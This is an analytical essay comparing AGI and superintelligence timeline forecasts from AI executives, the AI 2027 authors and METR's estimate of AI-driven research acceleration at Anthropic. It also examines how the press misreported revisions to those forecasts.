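| Most likely date | Altman, September 2025 | Models that do things people cannot | 2030 | Would be surprised otherwise |
| Most likely date | Hassabis, January 2026 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | By 2030 | A 50% chance |
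| Most likely date | Musk, January 2026 | AI smarter than any single person | 2026 or 2027 | "Might" for 2026, firm for 2027 |
| Most likely date | Amodei, February 2026 | "Powerful AI" | 2027 to early 2029 | A hunch, at roughly even odds |
| Most likely date | Altman, August 2026 | An internal system that OpenAI would call AGI | By the end of 2026 | Expects it |
| Company goal | Altman, October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | OpenAI might fail |
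| Claim of arrival | Altman, early 2026 | AGI, "or very close to it" | Already | Later called this "spiritual" |
| Claim of arrival | Brockman, September 2026 | AGI | Already | A personal view |

Only two of these statements, one by Hassabis and one by Amodei, include a probability of about 50%, so only those two can be read as medians.

Musk has kept the same milestone but moved its date. In March 2024 he wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year. The website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) counts that prediction as missed. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Musk said AI might reach that milestone by the end of the year and would do so no later than 2027. He has not proposed a test for "smarter than any human", so his supporters and critics could grade the new date differently.

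Hassabis has been more cautious. The ledger lists his forecast of AGI in five to ten years as pending, which means 2030 to 2035 counted from March 2025. In January 2026 he gave a 50% chance of a system with all of a person's cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. This puts his median at the start of the earlier range, so he had either moved his date up or meant "five to ten years" loosely.

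Altman's timeline is harder to establish because he has changed the milestone as well as the date. In a September 2024 essay, he wrote of reaching superintelligence in a "few thousand days", which would be March 2030 if that means 2,000 days and December 2032 if it means 3,000. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", which is a claim about know-how and gives no date. Some people took this, along with talk of new models, as a hint that OpenAI had already built AGI in secret. Fortune (2025) reported on 20 January that Altman had told them to lower their expectations, saying that OpenAI would not deploy AGI the next month, "nor have we built it".

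In September 2025, Altman said he would be surprised if the world did not have "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do" by 2030. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) introduced this in Fortune as a prediction of when AI will surpass human intelligence, but the statement is much weaker, since chess programs have for decades done things that people cannot do. Fortune's page is now dated 21 June 2026, so a reader could easily mistake the nine-month-old remark for a new one.

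### Amodei's "powerful AI"

Most headlines about executives that cite 2027 take the date from Amodei. He avoids the term AGI, which he considers imprecise and weighed down by science fiction. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* instead describes "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It could do anything a person working remotely can do with a computer, and could work on an assignment for hours, days or weeks without help. It would have no body, but it could operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its developer could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summarizes this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

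Some of this already exists. One of his examples is proving unsolved theorems, and OpenAI says in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that its latest model helped solve long-standing mathematical problems. Other parts of the description are hard to check because "most relevant fields" doesn't specify which fields count. Powerful AI is an easier milestone than ESPAI's HLMI because it requires no physical skill and has no limit on cost, but its standard of a Nobel Prize winner is far higher than HLMI's standard of an ordinary worker.

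Dario Amodei wrote in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. 2026 is therefore the earliest date he considered plausible. Someone who thought powerful AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2035 could have written the same sentence.

At Davos in January 2025, Amodei talked about AI that is better than almost all humans at almost everything. News reports gave his forecast as two to three years, which would run until January 2028. In the interview, with the *Wall Street Journal*, he said he didn't know whether it would be 2027 and that it might plausibly take longer, though not a great deal longer, so 2027 is a rough central guess. The phrase Ord criticizes, "most likely to happen in 2026-2027", comes from an essay Amodei published later that month arguing for strict controls on exports of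 AI chips to China. In February he wrote that a "country of geniuses" would "possibly" arrive by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030.

Anthropic then dropped the hedge in March 2025, when it announced its AI policy recommendations to the US government and said it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. The announcement cited *Machines of Loving Grace*, but that essay makes a weaker claim, giving only the earliest plausible date. A journalist could still have accurately reported, based on the announcement, that Anthropic expected powerful AI by early 2027.

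In January 2026, Amodei wrote in a second long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away but could also be considerably further off. His earliest date had moved from 2026 to 2027 in fifteen months. The next month, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he was about 90% confident of a country of geniuses within ten years. He also had a hunch, at roughly even odds, that it would take one to two years, or perhaps one to three.

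Those two numbers are the closest Amodei has come to giving a probability curve. Even odds within two or three years of February 2026 put his median in early 2028 or early 2029, later than the year usually attributed to him. Articles about him rarely mention his 90% point, which is around 2036.

### OpenAI's definitions and its 2028 goal

OpenAI has defined AGI in more than one way. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) quotes the company's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company has also described AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". A system could meet either definition without meeting the other. A model might be smarter than most people in conversation but too unreliable to do their jobs, while a collection of narrow machines could take over most work without being generally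 smart.

The word "most" in the charter's definition is easy to overlook. Forlini (2026) wrote in the Fortune article *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that OpenAI once defined AGI as a system that can perform "all" economically valuable work at least as well as people. The "all" definition would be close to ESPAI's full automation of labor, which AI researchers put in 2116. But a system could meet the charter's definition and still be worse than people at almost half of all work.

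OpenAI also has a scale of five levels, which became public in 2024: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. According to the newsletter enlightenedspectator, OpenAI doesn't identify any of the five as AGI. Altman told Bloomberg in January 2025 that AGI had become "a very sloppy term", and that some people would call each level AGI. By that summer he was calling it "not a super-useful term", which Fortune (2025) described as part of a wider retreat from AGI talk. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in April that AGI would arrive "within three to five years", but by August he was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI.

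In October 2025, Altman said OpenAI's goal was to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and to "define what that means rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI". He added that the company might fail completely. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* still used the term AGI in its headline, which described the goal as "full-blown AGI researchers by 2028".

Managers may set a goal they expect to hit, or one they have a 30% chance of hitting because it will make people work faster. Altman gave no probability for his goal of March 2028, so it could be earlier or later than his median forecast for the same milestone. The milestone is also much narrower than AGI in the charter's sense. An AI that could run OpenAI's experiments from start to finish might be no use to a hospital or a law firm, at least at first. Lifland and colleagues, an outside group that many people consider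 alarmist, expect a very similar AI, one that can replace a company's human researchers, in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress, which is slightly earlier than OpenAI's target.

OpenAI also had an interim goal of building an AI "research intern" by September 2026. That month, it announced in a post called *Research acceleration* that it had met this goal and was still aiming for the full researcher by March 2028. Brockman said in the same month that AGI had arrived. The two positions are compatible if AI research is among the valuable work that people still do better. But that would be a strange exception, since AI researchers work on computers and OpenAI has a strong incentive to automate their work first.

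### The Astra announcement

In August 2026, Altman told *TIME* that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system it would call AGI by the end of the year (eWeek, *OpenAI's Reset*, 2026). People outside the company might not see such a system, and OpenAI would decide for itself whether it qualified.

On 3 September, one week after eWeek's report, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can operate a computer much as a person does. Brockman's statements about AGI at the press briefing varied in strength. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) quotes the firmest: "For me personally, I do think we're there." Forlini quotes a weaker one: "It's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era." Brockman also predicted that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and said "it might be about this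 model". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he let users decide whether Astra meets the definition. He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", which Axios used in its headline.

Reports differ on whether OpenAI itself made the claim. Franzen wrote that the company considers Astra the likely onset of AGI. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI and that its president, Greg Brockman, was giving his own opinion. The second version fits Brockman's words better. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which a reporter asked him whether this was a formal declaration. He replied that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Under earlier agreements with Microsoft, declaring AGI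 would have reduced Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. The headline *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) accurately reports Brockman's personal belief but omits these qualifications.

Altman had used the same word earlier in the year, when he told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he explained that he had meant "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". In the passage reproduced in techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, he said AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs. In a later podcast, summarized in 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, he called AGI very close and said that GPT-5.6, the model before Astra, was near the threshold. A spiritual statement is hard to test against evidence, and a table of forecasts should not list it as the date of a measurable event.

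The best independent evidence about Astra comes from ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI on unfamiliar puzzle games. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the aim by trial and error. People can solve all of the games. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that Astra scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% when OpenAI's own software preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long sessions. With that software, it also needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of the levels. GPT-5.6 had scored 7.8%, by Forlini's account.

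Brockman announced that the benchmark was "saturated", meaning that models had nothing left to gain on it. ARC Prize, which has "AGI" in its name for the test, declined to call the result AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently, and it had warned at the benchmark's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, which Astra did not do. Co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

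Puzzle game results are weak evidence about whether Astra meets the charter's definition, since few people earn a living from such games. Some other results in OpenAI's launch post are more relevant. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work, and 40.9% on the company's own set of data science tasks. OpenAI gives no human scores for comparison, so these figures don't settle whether Astra meets the definition, but they make it hard to argue that it obviously does.

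Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales disputed the claim, telling Information Age (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026) that he would eat his hat if there were no trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. His standard was "all human cognitive capabilities", which is higher than either of OpenAI's definitions. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected to the definitions. She argued that which work is economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that "smarter than humans" means little until someone specifies which humans, at what, and with which tools. In her view, nobody can establish that Astra is AGI because there is no stable definition to judge it by. By contrast, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

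Some researchers think AGI arrived years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argued in 2023 that the language models of the time were already AGI, since they could do an open-ended range of tasks they hadn't been trained for. He tells Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that generality and level of ability are separate, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very good. Joscha Bach, who helped establish AGI as a research field, answers that a truly general system would not have to read the entire internet first. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer of the field, has used Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, but faster. These researchers may largely agree about what Astra can do and still date AGI to 2023, 2026 or a future year.

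### How AGI can be present and decades away

Much of the gap between Brockman's "we're there" and the LEAP panel's forecast of 2050 comes from different definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter requires AI to be better than people at most valuable work, while LEAP's definition covers every desk occupation.

Suppose, to simplify, that desk work makes up 60% of the value of all work and physical work the other 40%, and that AI does no physical work better than people. To meet the charter's definition, AI must be better at more than 50 of the 60 percentage points of desk work, or about 83% of it. If "economically valuable work" means only work done on a computer, the threshold falls to just over 30 points. Under LEAP's definition, an AI that was better at 59 of the 60 points would still fall short if the last point contained a whole occupation. The same model could therefore be AGI on the loose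 reading of the charter, fall well short on the strict reading and be further still from LEAP's standard. If the last few occupations take much longer than the rest, even people who agree about everything AI can do could give dates for AGI that are decades apart.

The two dates also differ because Brockman gave his own opinion, while LEAP reported its panel's median, which could stay the same even if a few panelists shared his view. The panelists answered four months before Astra, and some of them might give earlier dates now.

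Definitions explain much less of the gap for Amodei's date. A system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work on its own for weeks ought to do most desk jobs better than a strong professional. It might still fall short of LEAP's standard in some occupations or cost too much to run, but those shortfalls seem unlikely to last twenty years when millions of copies could work on removing them. Amodei gives roughly even odds by 2028 or 2029, while the LEAP experts' medians imply about a 20% chance of agreement on AGI by 2039. An expert who accepted Amodei's forecast could keep that figure at 20% only by expecting the panel to be very slow to agree, or obstacles in the last few occupations to be very hard to remove. Most of this gap is probably a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

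"AGI 2027", the last prediction in Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, can't be compared with the other forecasts because it gives no definition or probability. It could be an earliest plausible date, a most likely date or a slogan. The report appeared five weeks after Brockman's announcement, so Benaich either disagreed with Brockman about Astra or had a more demanding milestone in mind, and readers can't tell which. Some people would say that AGI as defined in OpenAI's charter, read loosely, had arrived before he published the prediction, while under LEAP's definition it would be one of the boldest forecasts anyone has made. The deadline is also unclear. It could be October or December 2027, since the report's predictions cover the following twelve months.

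### Incentives and inside knowledge

Many people discount executives' dates because the companies profit from them. When Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, Futurism observed that this "dovetails perfectly" with his business proposition that OpenAI can deliver if investors supply enough money and computing power. eWeek reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to spend about $750 billion on computing through 2030 and was preparing for a possible stock market listing by 2027, and that Anthropic might list even sooner. A company with such costs is worth far more to an investor who expects machines to take over most work within a few years than to one who expects it in 2050. Huang's declaration also serves his company's interests, since Nvidia sells the chips. Siegler, who writes about technology companies, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term and that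 Brockman had nothing to lose by using it. Altman has also called it an "irrelevant marketing term".

People who expect AGI soon are more likely to start an AI company, join one or put their savings into one, so the leaders of these companies would tend to give early dates even if they were all honest. Amodei's early dates also support the policies he favors, such as export controls, which seem more urgent if powerful AI is two years away than if it is twenty.

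But commercial interest doesn't always favor the earliest date. Altman dampened the rumors in January 2025 because a company that lets people expect AGI within a month will soon disappoint them. A firm preparing to go public also has legal reasons for caution, which may be why Brockman stressed that he was speaking personally. Under its old agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI stood to gain more control of its technology by declaring AGI, but it never did.

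Defenders of the executives usually argue that they see systems the public doesn't, which is plainly true over short periods. Altman knew what Astra could do before almost anyone else, and *TIME* watched 16 Astra agents work together on a research-level mathematics problem while the model was still unreleased. In August, Altman forecast that OpenAI would have a system it would call AGI within about four months. He based this partly on a model that already existed, but outsiders had little to go on besides his word.

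Executives' inside knowledge helps them less the further ahead they forecast. In January 2025, OpenAI was already testing its unreleased model, o3, and would soon sell it. To predict a "country of geniuses" by 2027, however, Amodei had to extrapolate from past progress. Outsiders can do that too, though with less data about what the companies are trying and how well it works. Inside knowledge is therefore a good reason to take an executive seriously about the next model, but a much weaker reason to prefer Amodei's 2027 date to other people's dates for the same milestone.

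Hassabis complicates both arguments. He runs one of the three leading laboratories, sees its unreleased models and works for a company that is spending heavily on AI. If money or inside knowledge determined an executive's date, his should be close to Amodei's. In early 2026 he gave a 50% chance of reaching, by 2030, a milestone that covers every human cognitive ability. His date is one or two years later than Amodei's hunch. That gap is small compared with the gap between either date and 2050, so the position they share as laboratory heads may well affect their forecasts. But they also disagree about how much is still missing, and Hassabis has long maintained that today's systems need a few more breakthroughs, particularly in scientific creativity.

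## Press reports that the authors of AI 2027 had delayed AGI

Outside the AI companies, the best-known source of a 2027 date is the scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. In January 2026, several newspapers reported that its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had pushed back his forecast, and one news site gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. Kokotajlo had pushed back his median for AGI by only about two and a half years. The rest of the apparent delay came from comparing dates for different milestones, and one of those dates was probably based on a co-author's assumptions. By November 2026, the authors were forecasting 2027 again, this time for the automation of AI research.

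### The scenario's year and the authors' medians

Kokotajlo and colleagues set the scenario in their most likely year for AGI. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median at the time was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031.

The year in the title was also Kokotajlo's median from December 2022 to January 2025, and the team began its first draft in January 2024. In February 2025, two months before publication, he moved his median to 2028, but the scenario kept 2027. He changed it mainly because of an argument from benchmark results that Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, were developing.

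The group largely avoids the word AGI in its modeling and forecasts narrower milestones instead. These four matter for what follows:

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | An AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI |
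| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

When the group gives a date for AGI in its record of past forecasts, it means TED-AI.

### Newspaper reports in January 2026

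The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a model of AI progress, came out at the end of December with a website where visitors can change the assumptions and see how the forecast dates change. The default forecast was based on Lifland's assumptions.

The new forecast estimates when AI will reach certain abilities. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* pointed out that the update did not predict if or when AI might destroy humanity, but other outlets presented it as a timeline for the end of humanity. The *Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The *Independent* wrote of a "doom timeline", and the *Daily Mirror* promised to reveal how long humanity had left. *Inc* reported that an expert who had predicted the end of humanity in 2027 was changing his timeline. The original scenario had two endings,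 and the authors wrote one of them to show a more hopeful outcome.

The years in the coverage varied with the milestone. eWeek put autonomous AI research in the early 2030s and superintelligence nearer 2034. TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) covered three milestones: superintelligence in the headline, a "doomer scenario" moved back to 2030 in the subheading, and AI that can write code autonomously in the opening sentence.

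Both 2030 and 2034 have some basis. Kokotajlo wrote in November 2025 that his usual answer was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though", but that was his date for AGI, not for superintelligence or doom. The 2034 date presumably came from the forecast the website displayed by default.

In a correction later that month, the AI Futures Project identified three errors and named the outlets that had made each one:

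| Error | *Guardian* | *Daily Mirror* | *Independent* | *Washington Post* | *Inc* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implying that the authors had been confident about 2027 | Yes | Yes | | | Yes |
| Comparing the old most likely year with a new date based on medians | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Presenting a result from Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

The *Washington Post* also compared the old most likely year with the new medians that Kokotajlo had posted on X. The medians were at least his own figures, but a median is a different point on a probability distribution from the most likely year.

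The date on the website came from running the model once with every assumption at its median value. The group cautions that this can differ a good deal from the median of many runs. For example, suppose the wait for a milestone, in years, is the product of two unknown factors, each equally likely to be 1, 2 or 10. If both take their median value, 2, the wait is 4 years. But the nine possible combinations give waits of 1, 2, 2, 4, 10, 10, 20, 20 and 100 years, with a median of 10.

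Lifland's median for TED-AI was January 2035. Superintelligence is a harder milestone, so his median for it can't have been earlier. If the 2034 date came from the default display, it was neither Lifland's forecast nor Kokotajlo's.

The group accepted part of the blame. It called the comparison of modes with medians wrong but "tricky", because it had not reported its new mode or its old medians very prominently. The note added to the scenario in November 2025 described the medians only as "somewhat longer". A reporter in January would have found 2027 in the title and dates in the 2030s on the new website, and would have had to search for comparable figures. The website did state that its default settings were Lifland's, and the group changed them to Kokotajlo's after the articles appeared.

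eWeek avoided the first error but made a subtler one. It explained that 2027 had been only a "central estimate" and not a certainty. Most readers would take a central estimate to be something like a median, and Kokotajlo had written that the authors' timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published".

### A change of two and a half years

The fairest comparison is between each man's medians for AGI at the two dates.

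| | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years later |
| Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years later |

(The group treats a bare year as the middle of that year.)

The most likely year moved less. Kokotajlo's probability curve from around this time, which Toby Ord discussed, peaked in 2028, one year later than the scenario's date for AGI.

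A reader who knew the scenario's title and then saw eWeek's date for superintelligence would have inferred a delay of seven years. That gap breaks down roughly as follows:

| Source of the difference | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using Kokotajlo's April 2025 median for AGI instead of the most likely year | 2027 | 2028 | 1 |
| Kokotajlo's change of mind about AGI | 2028 | End of 2030 | 2.5 |
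| Switching to superintelligence and, apparently, to Lifland's settings | End of 2030 | 2034 | 3.5 |

Most of the real change in the forecasts happened before January. Kokotajlo had moved his AGI date to the end of 2029 by August 2025 and to 2030 by November. Lifland had moved his to 2033 in July and to 2035 in November, so the new model's release did not push his date back.

In its headline, eWeek credited the course of AI progress with giving humanity more time. Kokotajlo had written that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, but the AI Futures Project attributes more of the shift in its forecast to better modeling than to new evidence. With Lifland's median settings, the model published alongside *AI 2027* put the "superhuman coder", a forerunner of the Automated Coder milestone, in January 2027. The new model put it in December 2031.

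About two of those five years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. The old model had left out the fact that research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, and a bug had exaggerated the help from intermediate systems. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and so did accounting for the computing power that experiments need. New estimates of other quantities added the last year. Of that year, 0.6 came from slower progress on a measure of coding ability than the old settings had predicted. By this accounting, that slower progress explains about an eighth of the five-year shift.

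Lifland had never fully trusted the old model. In April 2025, his median for the superhuman coder was 2030, while two versions of the model gave 2027 and 2028. His median for the Automated Coder in the new forecast was 2032, so his estimate for coding moved by about two years, while the model's moved by five.

In December, days before the newspapers reported a delay, Kokotajlo still expected roughly the events of the scenario, "just maybe taking a year or two longer". He added that he had private information pointing to somewhat earlier dates and expected to shift his forecast earlier in his next update.

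### Earlier dates in April and August

The next update, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), gave new medians for the Automated Coder and moved the group's TED-AI dates about a year and a half earlier. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved the coding dates again in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The table lists these forecasts alongside earlier and later ones.

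| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| April 2026 | TED-AI | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | Later |
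| November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

(The TED-AI dates for April are the January dates minus a year and a half.)

Comparing the most prominent date in each update can be misleading because the dates are for different milestones. Kokotajlo's January date for AGI was December 2030 and his August date for the Automated Coder was November 2027, which looks like a three-year shift, but his date for the Automated Coder had moved by about two years. His August date for the Automated Coder and his November date for SAR are both in 2027, which looks like no change, but his date for SAR had moved earlier by about a year.

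The April change was based mainly on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates an AI's "time horizon", the length of software task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and decided that an Automated Coder would need to complete year-long tasks 80% of the time, instead of three-year tasks.

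In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace described in AI 2027. At that rate, the scenario would move from full coding automation to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. They raised their estimate to about 75% in July and to between 70% and 90% in August.

By August they also had a method that didn't depend on time horizons. It starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling of the excess every five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.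 His overall median, from a fuller model that combined three methods, was six months earlier.

The August dates assumed that companies would go as fast as technically feasible. They were also very uncertain, especially Lifland's. The two men's medians for the Automated Coder were about two years apart, but Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of arrival by April 2030, and Lifland didn't reach 90% until October 2070.

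### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

A much larger change came less than three months later, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much of that speed was due to AI doing research work, but did not forecast when any milestone would arrive.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not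 have surprised the staff.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

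METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called that judgment substantially uncertain. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers. METR added that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

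Lifland and colleagues calculated from the report that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have had. This is close to the 1.72 obtained by counting 80% of the extra 0.9 in the main measurement (1 + 0.9 × 0.8). In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November. By this measure, events were five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

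An overall speedup of 1.7 or 2 implies a far larger effect on researchers, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through better methods and more computing power for training. If computing power keeps growing on trend, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the report and did not see the redacted evidence.

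Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that output is proportional to √(labor × computing power). If computing power stays on trend, finding better methods two to three times as fast therefore requires labor to be four to nine times as productive. Keeping up the pace takes more effort as the easier discoveries run out, and Cotra settles on a factor of about ten for labor. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a speedup of about twelve times. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

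Lifland and colleagues tried several extrapolations for SAR. Extending recent progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI had automated gave late 2027, and staff reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. Adding a lower estimate of AI's contribution in May (1.2 times) moved that median later, because it made such rapid growth less typical.

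Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, they concluded that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 and gave TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. They had published in a hurry because they thought the subject was urgent. They warned that the modeling might contain errors, but doubted that any would overturn the main conclusions.

The AI 2027 team wants an industry-wide pause in the development of the most advanced AI, and an early date strengthens the case for one. But in 2025 they had moved their dates later, which weakened that case, so advocacy alone doesn't explain the November change well.

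### Doubts about 2027

The forecast depends heavily on METR's central estimate. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times, and the same arithmetic would then give a contribution from AI of only 1.24 times. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 times that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed forecaster, had predicted for the year, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Mowshowitz found the report unsurprising because Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier, when it released Claude Opus 5.5.

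Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that people have begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. But he would be surprised if companies made no effort to slow down and still had nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028. He thus disagrees with the authors by about a year, and thinks ruling out 2027 is a clear mistake.

Karthik Tadepalli gives a more thorough reply in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). He had first written an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, but grew less comfortable with it. His main argument concerns the step from SAR to TED-AI. METR studied how far AI had automated AI research. Many people who expect AGI later accept that this automation may come soon, but think progress in other fields will then have to wait for things such as data from outside AI research. Faster work at Anthropic doesn't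 address their objection. An AI that designs excellent experiments on language models may still have few examples of how an experienced judge or hospital manager handles a difficult case.

This argument does not affect the SAR date, but it weakens the case for the TED-AI figure, which relies on the group's model to get from SAR to TED-AI. In December 2025, the group described the model's conversion of research ability into general ability as very rough.

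Tadepalli also doubts that AI's share of the acceleration is as high as 80%. METR found that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain a large part of the acceleration, but did not rule out computing power for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, doubling the growth rate of computing power for experiments would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic very probably expanded its computing power for experiments, because a company has good reason to give researchers more of it when they become more productive.

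He also distrusts the staff reports. The twelvefold speedup came from informal Slack polls that people answered with emoji reactions. Even a sevenfold speedup would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models, and he suspects that few of them would agree. OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade-off. The median answer was to give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of their team's computing power, to use the latest models instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speedup of about 1.3 for researchers and only 1.10 to 1.12 for progress overall.

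The two figures are not fully comparable, because OpenAI asked what the newest models add to GPT-5.2, which could already do a good deal of coding, and the answers came from a different company. But the gap between 1.3 and 12 is so wide that self-reports can't be considered very reliable, and one of the group's extrapolations depends on them. METR itself treated the polls as very loose evidence.

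Tadepalli also cites as evidence that Google DeepMind has caught up with its competitors on public benchmarks, even though its figures for research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If AI assistance were already the decisive advantage, Google should have fallen further behind. He concedes that Google may still trail on unreleased models.

### Research automation and superintelligence in the November coverage

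*Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Associated Press, via Scripps News, 2026) opens with METR's actual finding, that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. That describes the current pace of development and doesn't imply any date.

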